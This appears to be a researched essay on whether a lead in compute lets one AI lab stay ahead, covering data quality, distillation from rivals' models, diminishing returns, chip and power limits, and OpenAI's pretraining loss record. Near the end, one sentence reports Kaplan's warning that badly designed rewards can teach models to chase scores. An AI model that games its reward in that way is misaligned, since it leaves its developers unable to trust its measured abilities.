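Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues in a blog post that a large fraction of "algorithmic" progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. The main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Millidge says their architecture and training setup are practically identical, yet Qwen3 is vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests used to judge models. Millidge also argues that a model with GPT-4's compute but GPT-3's data would do much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. In Millidge's view, observers tend to credit the improvement to scale because nobody has published such a model.

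If this is right, a lab short of chips can also try to catch up by buying or generating data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay people to write and label training examples, each had about $1 billion in revenue when Beren wrote, most of it apparently from big AI labs. That is far less than the labs spend on chips. But rich labs can outspend others on data too, and Beren thinks their data budgets may be growing three- to fourfold a year. Training on data that resembles the tests also makes a lagging lab look closer to the leaders than it is, because its scores rise faster than its abilities on other tasks.

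Beren bases the claim on an impression from training models, and describes the evidence as "theoretically just vibes". To test it properly, Beren proposes training a 2022 design and a 2025 design, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data, with the same compute, to see which change accounts for the gain. Until someone publishes that comparison, the split between data and algorithms is a guess. The claim also undermines the assumption in *Meek Models* that the text is fixed, because a law for predicting one body of text can't describe progress that comes from changing the text.

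### Inventing better methods

A lab with few chips has a reason to look for methods that need less compute. The Chinese lab DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model must hold in memory as it reads, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute and grades a group of answers against one another. Large labs may be slower to try such ideas, because a risky change that fails in a much larger run wastes much more compute.

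In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI examined whether these savings could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, and doubted that smaller labs have any advantage in invention. Rich labs can run more experiments, gain more from scale-dependent improvements and pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices. Google and OpenAI also produced the Transformer, scaling laws and the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, though Ho concedes that some of those discoveries may not have needed much compute. Even so, a lab with fewer experiments and no advantage in staff would have to invent far more than the leader to make up for a tenfold shortage.

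### Reproducing what the leaders have built

A follower can save more compute by learning what already works. Final training runs take only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute, so a competitor that could skip the failed experiments might build a similar model with a tenth of the total. In theory, that would offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

Some reproductions have been quick. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details, a small academic team that knew only the broad outline of the design built a rival, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used roughly half the training compute by Ho's estimate. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread faster. Several labs released their own within months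 of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Ho also passes on a rumor that Anthropic had reasoning working about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Part of this speed may come from knowing that something is possible, which lets a lab commit people and chips to it with confidence.

If followers skipped the experiments, they would spend a larger share of their research budgets on final training runs than OpenAI does. Denain and Wu found little sign of this in the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai. Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's was higher but fell to about 12% when they excluded its video models. Copying had not removed the need for experiments at either company.

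Ho adds that copying takes time and that leaders copy too. A follower that understood a new model perfectly on release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep advancing during those months. Rich labs also read poor labs' papers and can inspect their models when these are open. Ho cites one estimate of such spillovers between companies, in which a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor measure of model quality, but an effect of that size is no evidence that spillovers could replace 90% of a lab's compute.

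### Training on the leaders' outputs

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match a larger one's full set of probabilities for every next token. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal those probabilities, so competitors train on the models' answers and, where they can get it, the written reasoning behind them. In effect, the follower benefits from compute the leader has already used.

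Training on another model's worked reasoning can improve a small model much more than training on answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this with a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, which initially solved fewer than 1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Training on questions and answers alone raised this to 3%, while training on worked reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models raised it to between 52% and 55%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, training on worked reasoning brought the model to only 12 to 16%, barely better than the 11% it reached with answers alone.

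Larger students absorb more. When DeepSeek released R1, it also used R1's outputs to train several smaller models, starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
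| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are those the model uses for each token. AIME is an American high-school mathematics contest, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but scored little better than guessing on GPQA. Ho infers from these results that distillation saved several times the pretraining compute as measured by GPQA and at least a hundred times as measured by MATH, so the size of the saving depends heavily on the test.

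*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger gain, with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later R1 scoring 86% on the 2024 AIME. Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 scores 85.7%, supposedly with nearly 60,000 times the training compute. That ratio probably leaves out the small model's original pretraining. Qwen3 uses only about 22 billion parameters for each token, nearly three times as many as the small model has, so it would have to have trained on some 20,000 times as much text to reach that ratio. The 0.3-point difference in scores is only a tenth of one problem, because the two 2024 AIME papers contain 30 problems in total.

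Evidence on broad ability is scarcer and points to smaller savings. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports results close to those of similarly sized Qwen3 models after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Because the training combined distillation with other improvements, Ho treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models that taught them, and human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do worse on tasks that depend on recalling facts. From these two cases, Ho guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

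In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic named seven labs and reported much larger volumes, including 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, 23 million by Moonshot over the same months and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Part of the increase may reflect better detection.

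Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since it sells the model in question and campaigns for export controls, but it isn't the only accuser. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had harvested its models' outputs. In September, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the FBI and two other American agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives a Chinese response from Tian Feng, former dean of SenseTime's Intelligence Industry Research Institute, who calls distillation a common industry technique and the charges an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic later included SenseTime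 among the seven labs it named.

The counts don't show how much the labs gained. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the February exchanges of MiniMax and Moonshot came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's set of worked examples for fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining, had 20 billion. At the same length per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, at least as much text as Chinchilla was trained on. Some of that traffic wasn't meant for training, because Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own research software. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distill R1, so the supply of answers probably no longer limits followers.

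The limit on copying is more likely to be the training that comes after it. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled data mainly gives a model a starting point. The large gains come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In that stage a model has to learn from its own attempts, which the lab must generate on its own chips. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without distilled examples, though less efficiently, so they aren't strictly necessary even at the start. Beren adds that American labs do something similar to distillation by paying human experts to write out their reasoning. Chinese labs copy models because it is cheaper, and could hire their own experts if they lost access.

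In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert agrees that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning takes up more of training. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that a smaller, unexpected one may work better. If Beren and Lambert are right, cutting Chinese labs off from distillation would slow them less than Anthropic suggests. But the labs' own compute would matter more, which weakens the case that copying can replace it.

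### Catching up with a level and overtaking a lab

The 25-month calculation assumes that the leader makes no further progress. If the leader's training compute instead grew fivefold a year, with the same threefold annual gains in efficiency, its effective compute would increase about 290-fold over those 25 months. A follower with constant chips would reach the leader's old level, but the gap would have grown from tenfold to 290-fold. If the follower's compute also grew fivefold a year, the gap would stay tenfold and the follower would remain ten months behind.

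Ho says that, for all three ways of saving compute, only gains that favor the smaller lab can change the ratio. Distillation favors the smaller lab. If distillation cut the compute it needed by a factor of four, a tenfold gap would shrink to 2.5-fold, and with effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the lag would fall from ten months to four. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That agrees with Ho's guess, but it would also fit a gap in training compute that was well below tenfold to begin with.

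Distillation reduces the ratio only once. A follower can renew the saving by copying each new model, but the savings don't accumulate, because it can only copy what the leader has already built. To overtake, the follower needs methods that improve faster than the leader's. If its efficiency rose fourfold a year against the leader's threefold, with compute growing equally on both sides, closing a tenfold gap would take eight years. A single tenfold breakthrough would close the gap at once if the follower kept it secret, but many Chinese labs publish their methods and release their models. Ho regards reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced, as perhaps the only recent advance that large.

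A distilled model sometimes beats the model it learned from. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, which he credits largely to Anthropic distilling Opus into it. A Chinese lab might likewise pass an American model that is a few months old, and might briefly lead if its release fell just before the next American one. A lab close behind the leader can also profit more easily from a lucky discovery. Buyers may find a cheaper model that matches last winter's best good enough, and its sales take revenue that the leader would have spent on chips.

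The leader can slow the copying by keeping its best models to itself. Anthropic reports no attempts to distill its most powerful Mythos models, which the general public cannot use. Copying is much harder to control when models are on general sale. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a gray market in which Chinese customers buy access to Claude at 70 to 90% below the official price, partly because resellers also sell records of the conversations to AI developers. The American government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's newest models at the end of June 2026. Uren writes that these controls would probably have stopped the copying, but only because they kept almost everyone from using the models.

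## The case that scaling meets diminishing returns and physical limits

Both cases so far assume that compute will keep growing about fivefold a year. Other researchers accept that this growth drove the progress since 2020 but doubt that it can continue. Some argue that each further gain requires a multiple of the compute needed for the last one. Others argue that the supply of chips, electricity and investment can't keep multiplying. Either problem would slow the whole field, but the effect on the leading lab is less clear.

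### The price of each further gain

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that small gains in accuracy require large increases in compute. He draws on charts by Kaplan and colleagues that show loss falling in a straight line as compute grows. Both axes are logarithmic, and halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times as much compute. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so a model 10% more accurate takes almost seven times the compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor.

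Ord thinks better methods don't change this pattern. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, reaching any given level of quality takes a third as much compute as it did the year before, but reaching the next level still takes the same multiple of the compute needed for the present one.

The millionfold figure is probably too high because it comes from the fit to total loss. A factor of about 1,000 is more plausible for the reducible part. Ord also notes that the Chinchilla results bend away from a straight line, which he treats as a sign of even worse returns, but a floor under the loss would bend the curve in the same way even if the reducible part followed a power law exactly. The argument still holds with a milder exponent, because each halving multiplies the compute needed by the same large factor.

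None of this means that scaling has stopped working. Gwern notes in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that returns have always diminished, so the phrase describes something new only if results fall below the known power law. Ord takes no position on whether they will. He objects that even when the law holds, small gains require large increases in compute.

Labs scaled anyway because in 2020 a big company could afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible reward was a system that could do much of the world's work. Ord adds that revenue may grow much faster than technical measures of quality. If revenue grew proportionally more than compute, returns to investment would rise with size, and a few companies would each invest as much as they could. A lead in compute could compound under that condition, so steeply diminishing returns in loss don't rule it out.

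OpenAI has published charts showing its compute and revenue both tripling every year, and has presented the growth in compute as the cause of the growth in revenue. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord doubts this, because revenue also depends on customers, competitors and prices, and it would be a fluke for it to stay exactly proportional to compute while training methods changed. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford, and doesn't believe that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue. Even if revenue were exactly proportional to compute, that would not make a lead in compute compound.

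### The "wall" of 2024

People have announced the end of scaling several times. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reported that diminishing returns already seemed to be slowing the growth of the largest training runs. Such claims grew much louder in late 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the best-known advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery once again". *Is AI progress slowing down?* describes how industry insiders came to treat model scaling as dead and to put their hopes in inference scaling, which means letting a model compute for longer on each question. The essay called it premature to declare model scaling dead.

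Training compute has kept growing, by Epoch AI's estimate, and OpenAI's loss records show its pretraining improving faster since early 2026. The case for diminishing returns held up only in part. A bigger pretraining run stopped being the obvious next step. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and labs moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

Sutskever gave a fuller account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, now dating the age of scaling to roughly 2020 to 2025. Companies had loved pretraining for its low risk, because more data and compute reliably gave a better model. But the supply of text is finite, and he didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He said the field was back to research, "just with big computers". He argued that new ideas need few chips, since no experiment in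 the original Transformer paper used more than 64 of 2017's GPUs, which he equated to about two of today's.

Sutskever conceded in the same interview that building the very best system takes far more compute than proving an idea, and that compute becomes one of the big differentiators when every lab works within the same paradigm. He also agreed with Patel's objection that the Transformer took over only because people kept validating it at larger scales.

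His own company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), then followed this course. SSI, which has no product or revenue, announced in July 2026 that an investment from Nvidia would let it multiply its compute by ten within a year. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, quotes the company's explanation: "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." Nvidia (2026) says it invested after getting rare access to that research, though it also sells the chips. Sutskever evidently doubts that scaling up the same recipe will work well, but he still wants much more compute once he has a different recipe.

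Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, has challenged more directly the belief that bigger is always better. She questioned it in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), as part of a critique of rules that single out models by the compute used to train them. In her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that it is wrong. Meta's Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, and Aya 23, also with 8 billion, outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Dubach, who follows AI investment for his own portfolio, reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that she finds the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. He thinks she is either early to a great insight or about to be very publicly wrong.

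Hooker's comparisons of small and large models support a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. They compare new small models with old large ones, so they mix the effect of size with the effect of years of better data and methods. Parameter count also measures a model's size, not the compute used to train it, and developers now train small models on far more text than they used to. The examples are good evidence that a lab can't rely on size alone, but weak evidence about how two labs with current methods would compare if they differed only in chips.

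Ord's position in February 2026 was the most specific. He expected scaling's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half. It would still matter but would no longer be "the main determinant of who is in front", and researchers would count for more. He allowed that new kinds of scaling might keep arriving, each taking over as the last ran out. He expected only a little slowing in 2026 and an appreciable amount from 2027, because reinforcement learning still had room to grow. He estimated that it could grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Sutskever had heard three months earlier that labs already spent more on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. If so, much of that room had gone. OpenAI's loss records count against even the mild slowdown Ord expected for 2026, but his main forecast is still open.

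### Waiting for factories and power

The limits on supply would apply even if returns didn't diminish. In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because bigger projects have longer lead times, which they define as the time between planning a new model and deploying it. A lab can rent a few hundred chips within days, but if it needs a hundred thousand, it has to wait for someone to build a data center.

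| What the lab needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Chips of its own | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| A data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center and a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

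From the first row to the last, investment increases tenfold four times, and the wait grows by four to five years. Edelman and Ho round this to one more year for every tenfold increase in investment.

Longer waits slow growth because investors don't commit everything at once. Scaling a $10 billion cluster a thousandfold would cost at least $10 trillion, with no assurance of a return, and Sam Altman of OpenAI met disbelief when he tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024. Edelman and Ho expect investors to grow compute in steps and check the returns after each one, so a longer wait at each step delays the decision on the next.

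Edelman and Ho apply this rule to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster in a little over five years, around 2030. But the rule adds a year for each tenfold increase, and a 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold one on a log scale, so each 2.2-fold step takes about a third of a year longer than the one before. The first takes about 1.2 years and the fifth about 2.5, which delays the trillion-dollar cluster to around 2035. Edelman and Ho also think it plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months, in which case the cluster would arrive in 2032.

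The slowdown hasn't come so far. OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025, and the 2.2-fold trend would have taken that to $29 billion a year later. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had testified that the company would spend $50 billion that year. The computing power of the world's largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to a later Epoch AI count. Companies have also built faster than usual, with xAI finishing the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. Labs now sign contracts in advance for years of capacity, which weakens the assumption that investors wait for results before each step. Some projects still face long waits, however. Meta expects to finish Hyperion, a data center of more than 1.5 gigawatts, in 2029 or 2030.

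Electricity may be the hardest limit to overcome. OpenAI's figures imply that computing power per gigawatt grew by about a third each year, so if total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, electricity use must nearly double annually. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and chip factories are no quicker. TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024, while a single lab investing $300 billion might want tens or hundreds of millions of chips.

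Besides a processor, a finished AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. The scarcest of the three limits output, so a new processor factory doesn't increase it while memory is short. Supply is tight enough that renting a GPU for an hour cost about 30% more by May 2026 than at the start of the year. But supply does respond to demand. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

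The computing power of the chips sold each quarter across the industry has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant.

### When the leading labs run out of headroom

The leading labs have been able to grow faster than the chip supply because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. It then took a simple case in which the two labs have 20%, quadruple their compute every year, and the world's total triples. Their share rises by a third each year:

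| Year | Share of the two labs | Growth of everyone else's compute in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | |
| 1 | 27% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 63% | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3 times |

The two labs' share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. It would reach 100% after about five years and seven months, so the labs' growth must fall to the world's rate before then, or the world's must rise to theirs. The last column, calculated from the same numbers, shows who would lose share to the labs in the meantime. The limit would come sooner if other frontier labs grew as fast. Five labs that started with 45% between them would reach 100% in less than three years.

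Making the world's computing power grow faster would take a lot of money. Spending on AI chips and data centers will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output and about 3% of America's. It already takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that lead the build-out. Their spending has grown about 70% a year, and chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year. Together, these increase the computing power they buy about 2.5-fold a year, which matches the growth in chip sales.

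Increasing the world's compute fourfold each year would require spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, over $7 trillion in 2029 and nearly $20 trillion in 2030, close to a fifth of current annual world output. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically. These figures don't refute the view of people who expect that to happen, but the speed-up would have to arrive within a few years, before spending runs out of room to grow.

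### What a slowdown would delay

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in compute would hold back AI ability. It measures ability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

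Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency in turn grows with the compute spent on experiments, while new ideas may get harder to find. After a while, the growth rate of efficiency settles at a fixed proportion of the growth rate of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute keep their shares of the total, everything on the right-hand side grows in proportion to compute:

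growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate c from OpenAI's record since 2018, over which its research compute and its models' time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. On this estimate, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. If OpenAI only doubled its research compute in a year, task lengths would roughly double, whereas on the old trend they more than tripled.

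The proportionality requires that ten times the training compute always lengthens the tasks models can complete by the same factor. The researchers tested this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods. A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well across about four orders of magnitude in compute, with each tenfold increase making the tasks about 2.8 times as long. Size clearly helps when methods stay the same, a comparison Hooker's examples don't make. However, the gains flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, and the researchers don't treat two families as decisive.

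The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which imply that growth in its compute slows from about 2028, and assumes that the slower rate continues. Models would then be able to do tasks that take a person a month, at 50% reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because models reach the easier ones while compute is still growing quickly. If the flattening at the top is real, the delays are longer, and even one-week tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

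The most important assumption is that experiments alone limit algorithmic progress. This excludes the case in which AI systems that do research speed up their own improvement. Including human staff as an input changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. The spending projections are also out of date. The Information described them in September 2025 as a $350 billion problem, and by April 2026 OpenAI planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. The two totals may not cover the same costs, but a larger plan would probably postpone the slowdown and the delays it is forecast to cause.

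### A slowdown and the order of the labs

Progress could slow without stopping. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a halt in 2029, because even a constant budget buys new and better chips every year. If spending stopped growing tomorrow, after a period of 2.5-fold growth in chip sales, and nobody retired old hardware, the world's stock of compute would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second. If methods also kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would rise about fivefold annually, compared with about fifteenfold when training compute grows fivefold. The threefold figure may be too high, since a lab with fewer chips for experiments might find better methods more slowly.

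The effect of a slowdown on the ranking of labs depends on which labs slow down. If every lab slows equally, the ratios between them stay the same and the leader's advantage in time gets longer. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute is 17 months behind, but that lag becomes 40 months if everyone's compute only doubles each year. If methods also provide a threefold gain each year, the same slowdown lengthens the lag from 10 months to 15. Limits that slow every lab equally therefore don't level the field, because the follower must wait longer to reach any level that the leader has already reached.

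However, the leader may slow down first. Under Epoch AI's lead-time rule, a lab ten times smaller waits a year less for its next expansion. If its compute tripled annually while the leader's only doubled, a tenfold gap would close in a little under six years. This catch-up requires a constraint that affects only the largest projects, such as the time it takes to build a giant campus. A shortage of chips, memory or grid connections affects everyone, and the capacity goes to whoever has reserved it. In the headroom example, the smaller companies' growth collapses.

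Gundlach and colleagues argue that diminishing returns may still shrink the difference that customers notice, even while the ratio of compute stays constant. But Ord suggests that current models learn so inefficiently, compared with people, that someone may discover a method with much stronger returns to scale and then run it on existing data centers. A small lab could well make the discovery. SSI had to find an investor before it could scale up its research, and will need a year to get the chips. A lab that already had the chips could start as soon as it learned the idea.

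## How much capability more compute buys today

In November 2026, OpenAI published how well each of its base models since GPT-3.5 predicts text, data that had been missing from the dispute over diminishing returns. A base model is what pretraining produces, before reinforcement learning turns it into an assistant. Labs usually keep this measurement private, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing it would show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

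### OpenAI's loss record

The test text is a sample of OpenAI's own code that the models hadn't seen in training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and a model at 0.76 about 47%. OpenAI links these modest changes to large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open problems in mathematics of the kind OpenAI had been posing to its models for more than a year. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and concedes that nobody could have predicted which loss would bring which ability.

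*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two joined straight lines to the pretraining losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, a lab would go from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with nearly three years at the old rate.

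Standard scaling laws suggest that progress should slow down instead. If fivefold growth in compute cuts the reducible loss by 15% a year, a reducible loss of 0.40 falls by 0.06 in the first year, 0.05 in the second and 0.04 in the third. Constant growth in compute therefore gives smaller and smaller steps, and bigger steps require effective compute to grow faster than before. How much faster depends on the floor under the loss, which OpenAI says it doesn't know. The table below, a rough calculation, starts from a loss of 0.90 and an exponent of 0.1:

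| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in effective compute for a fall of 0.022 | Yearly growth in effective compute for a fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 times | 7 times |
| 0.2 | 1.4 times | 12 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 140 times |

The figures in the middle column are far below the fivefold annual growth in training compute across the field, even before adding any gain from better methods. So until 2026, OpenAI can't have been putting most of its growing compute into lowering loss. The figures in the last column are probably too high for new chips alone to explain, since OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. To achieve the recent fall in loss, OpenAI must also have found better methods or data, or moved a larger share of its chips into pretraining.

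OpenAI's own explanation fits this. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed version. Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud. Since a very large run usually takes three or four months, that was enough time for a few overlapping scale-ups on chips the company already had. gw isn't certain this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis that any more dramatic account has to improve on.

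If gw is right, the steep line partly reflects delayed progress. Measured from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 by late 2026 averages about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the old rate instead of seven times. This account also weakens the simplest form of the compute argument, because it implies that OpenAI's base models hardly improved for two years while its chip supply grew, and that it needed working methods before the chips could lower the loss.

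Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be a measurement artifact. OpenAI concedes that it holds out only a small amount of data for this test, and code is a narrow sample of text. A lab that trains on more and better code will improve faster on code than on other writing. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, could also distort the curve. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with about twice the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary packs more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict, so an equally skilled model gets a higher loss. If OpenAI didn't correct for the switch, the record understates its progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. That could flatten the early part of the curve, but it could explain the 2026 drop only if the tokenizer changed again.

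Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper, published Anthropic's loss curve in December. That curve also falls over time, but Anthropic uses its own test data, so its losses aren't comparable with those measured on OpenAI's data.

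*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's record as rare evidence from a closed lab that pretraining still works. That is hard to dispute for 2026, but the same record comes close to a plateau over the previous three years.

### The flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI's base models improved very little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years later, but the finished models improved much more. Their time horizon, METR's measure of task length, rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 6 hours for GPT-5.2, a 90-fold increase, according to figures collected in Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

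Kaplan used this mismatch to argue against Pachocki's proposal that labs agree on limits based on loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the supporting figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. They set each model's loss beside its score on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

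| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had practically identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 is the table's closest test of pretraining alone, because OpenAI made it much larger than GPT-4o and didn't train it to reason at length. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. The better base model helped, but less than half as much as o3's training helped a base model no better than GPT-4o's. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that labs could game such a limit, and that it would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach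 models to chase scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another objection from the reply, that labs waiting at the limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

Pachocki had already conceded in OpenAI's post that loss is an imperfect measure of capability, partly because step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

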